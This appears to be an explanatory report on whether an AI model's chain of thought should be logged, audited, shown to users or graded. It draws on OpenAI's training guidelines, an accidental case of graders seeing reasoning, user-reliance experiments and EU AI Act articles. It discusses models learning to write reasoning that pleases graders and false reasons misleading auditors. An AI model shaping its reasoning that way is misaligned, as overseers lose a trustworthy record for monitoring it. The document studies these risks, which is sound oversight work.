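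In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before it continues training its most advanced models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that the guidelines recommend keeping a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. They also recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, so that agents and employees can't alter the record. Such storage would not stop the developer from training on the record, so the rule about graders is needed to prevent that. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not how companies use models afterwards, and OpenAI expects to revise them.

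Developers can also break such a rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses one case, in which OpenAI discovered that graders had seen some of the chains of thought produced while training several models, including those from 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts at tasks. OpenAI discovered this only after it built a system to search past training runs for such mistakes. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8 per cent of training episodes for three of its models.

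OpenAI checked for damage and found that access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the risk of using these models. But an effect too small for these tests to detect could still matter in a very large training run, and a general monitorability score might not register a change in rare but important statements. Outsiders also cannot check everything, because the size of the training run is a commercial secret. Redwood added that keeping reasoning away from graders may not be enough, because other parts of training can also affect the reasoning.

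### Does seeing the reasons help users?

Experiments suggest that people who read an AI advisor's reasons often accept more of its advice, both good and bad, when ideally they would accept more of the good and less of the bad. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues had people work on three kinds of task with an AI system about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

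In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Sources and inconsistencies give readers something to check, which a consistent explanation without sources does not.

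Greater reliance isn't always harmful. Suppose an AI system gives the right advice for 80 patients out of 100, and showing its reasons makes doctors accept an extra 10 per cent of its recommendations, whether right or wrong. They will follow right advice for 8 more patients and wrong advice for 2 more. Doctors make more correct decisions, although they are no better at recognising the system's mistakes. Patients may be worse off overall if the 2 added mistakes are much more serious than the 8 avoided.

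Explanations can help people catch an AI's mistakes if checking the explanation takes less effort than solving the problem alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* with 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI's help. Whether people relied too much on the AI depended on how difficult the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much they could earn by being right. A hospital might therefore do better to show a doctor the part of the scan behind a recommendation than several pages of reasoning.

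These experiments used explanations meant for readers. A raw chain of thought is usually longer and harder to check, so it may help users even less. Nothing in the experiments suggests that users could spot an influence that the text leaves out. Users may gain more from a record of what the system did. OpenAI has made it easier for users to inspect long sessions, including the model's actions and any interventions by a monitor.

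### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring, credit and medicine. The provider develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which is the hospital in the example, uses it.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. The article does not mention chains of thought, so it leaves open how much of the reasoning a provider must record. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where relevant, explain how to collect and interpret the logs.

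Article 26 requires the hospital to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. That may be too short to connect advice with its results. If a treatment takes two years to succeed or fail, the hospital could lawfully delete the log before anyone knows whether the advice was good. Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about them.

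Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including those that prioritise emergency patients, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A hospital would not have to hand over the chain of thought, which can omit so much that it might not explain the decision anyway.

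An amending law of July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The right to an explanation depends on a system counting as high-risk, so in practice it will probably be delayed too. None of the four articles prohibits a developer from training on the reasoning in its logs.

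### The four decisions compared

| Decision | Main benefit | Main risk | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a log of reasoning and actions | Investigators can work out what happened and why, and developers can test new safeguards | Private details may leak, records may be incomplete or falsified, and the developer may be tempted to train on them | Strong that logs can help, from METR's detailed investigation of one incident; weaker on how much future models will reveal |
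| Let auditors read it | People outside the developer can check its claims | False reasons may mislead auditors, who may also depend on the developer for access | Mixed: reasoning helped METR and some monitors, but made one AI monitor miss far more violations |
| Show it to users | Users may accept more good advice, and can catch mistakes if the reasons are easy to check | Users may accept more bad advice, and choose systems whose reasoning sounds impressive | Moderate for explanations in general, from several experiments; weak for raw chains of thought |
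| Let it affect training scores | The developer could correct faulty reasoning directly | The model may learn to write what graders like, which makes the log less useful to everyone else | Strong in theory, but limited in practice: OpenAI found no measurable damage from its accidental exposure, and its tests could have missed small effects |
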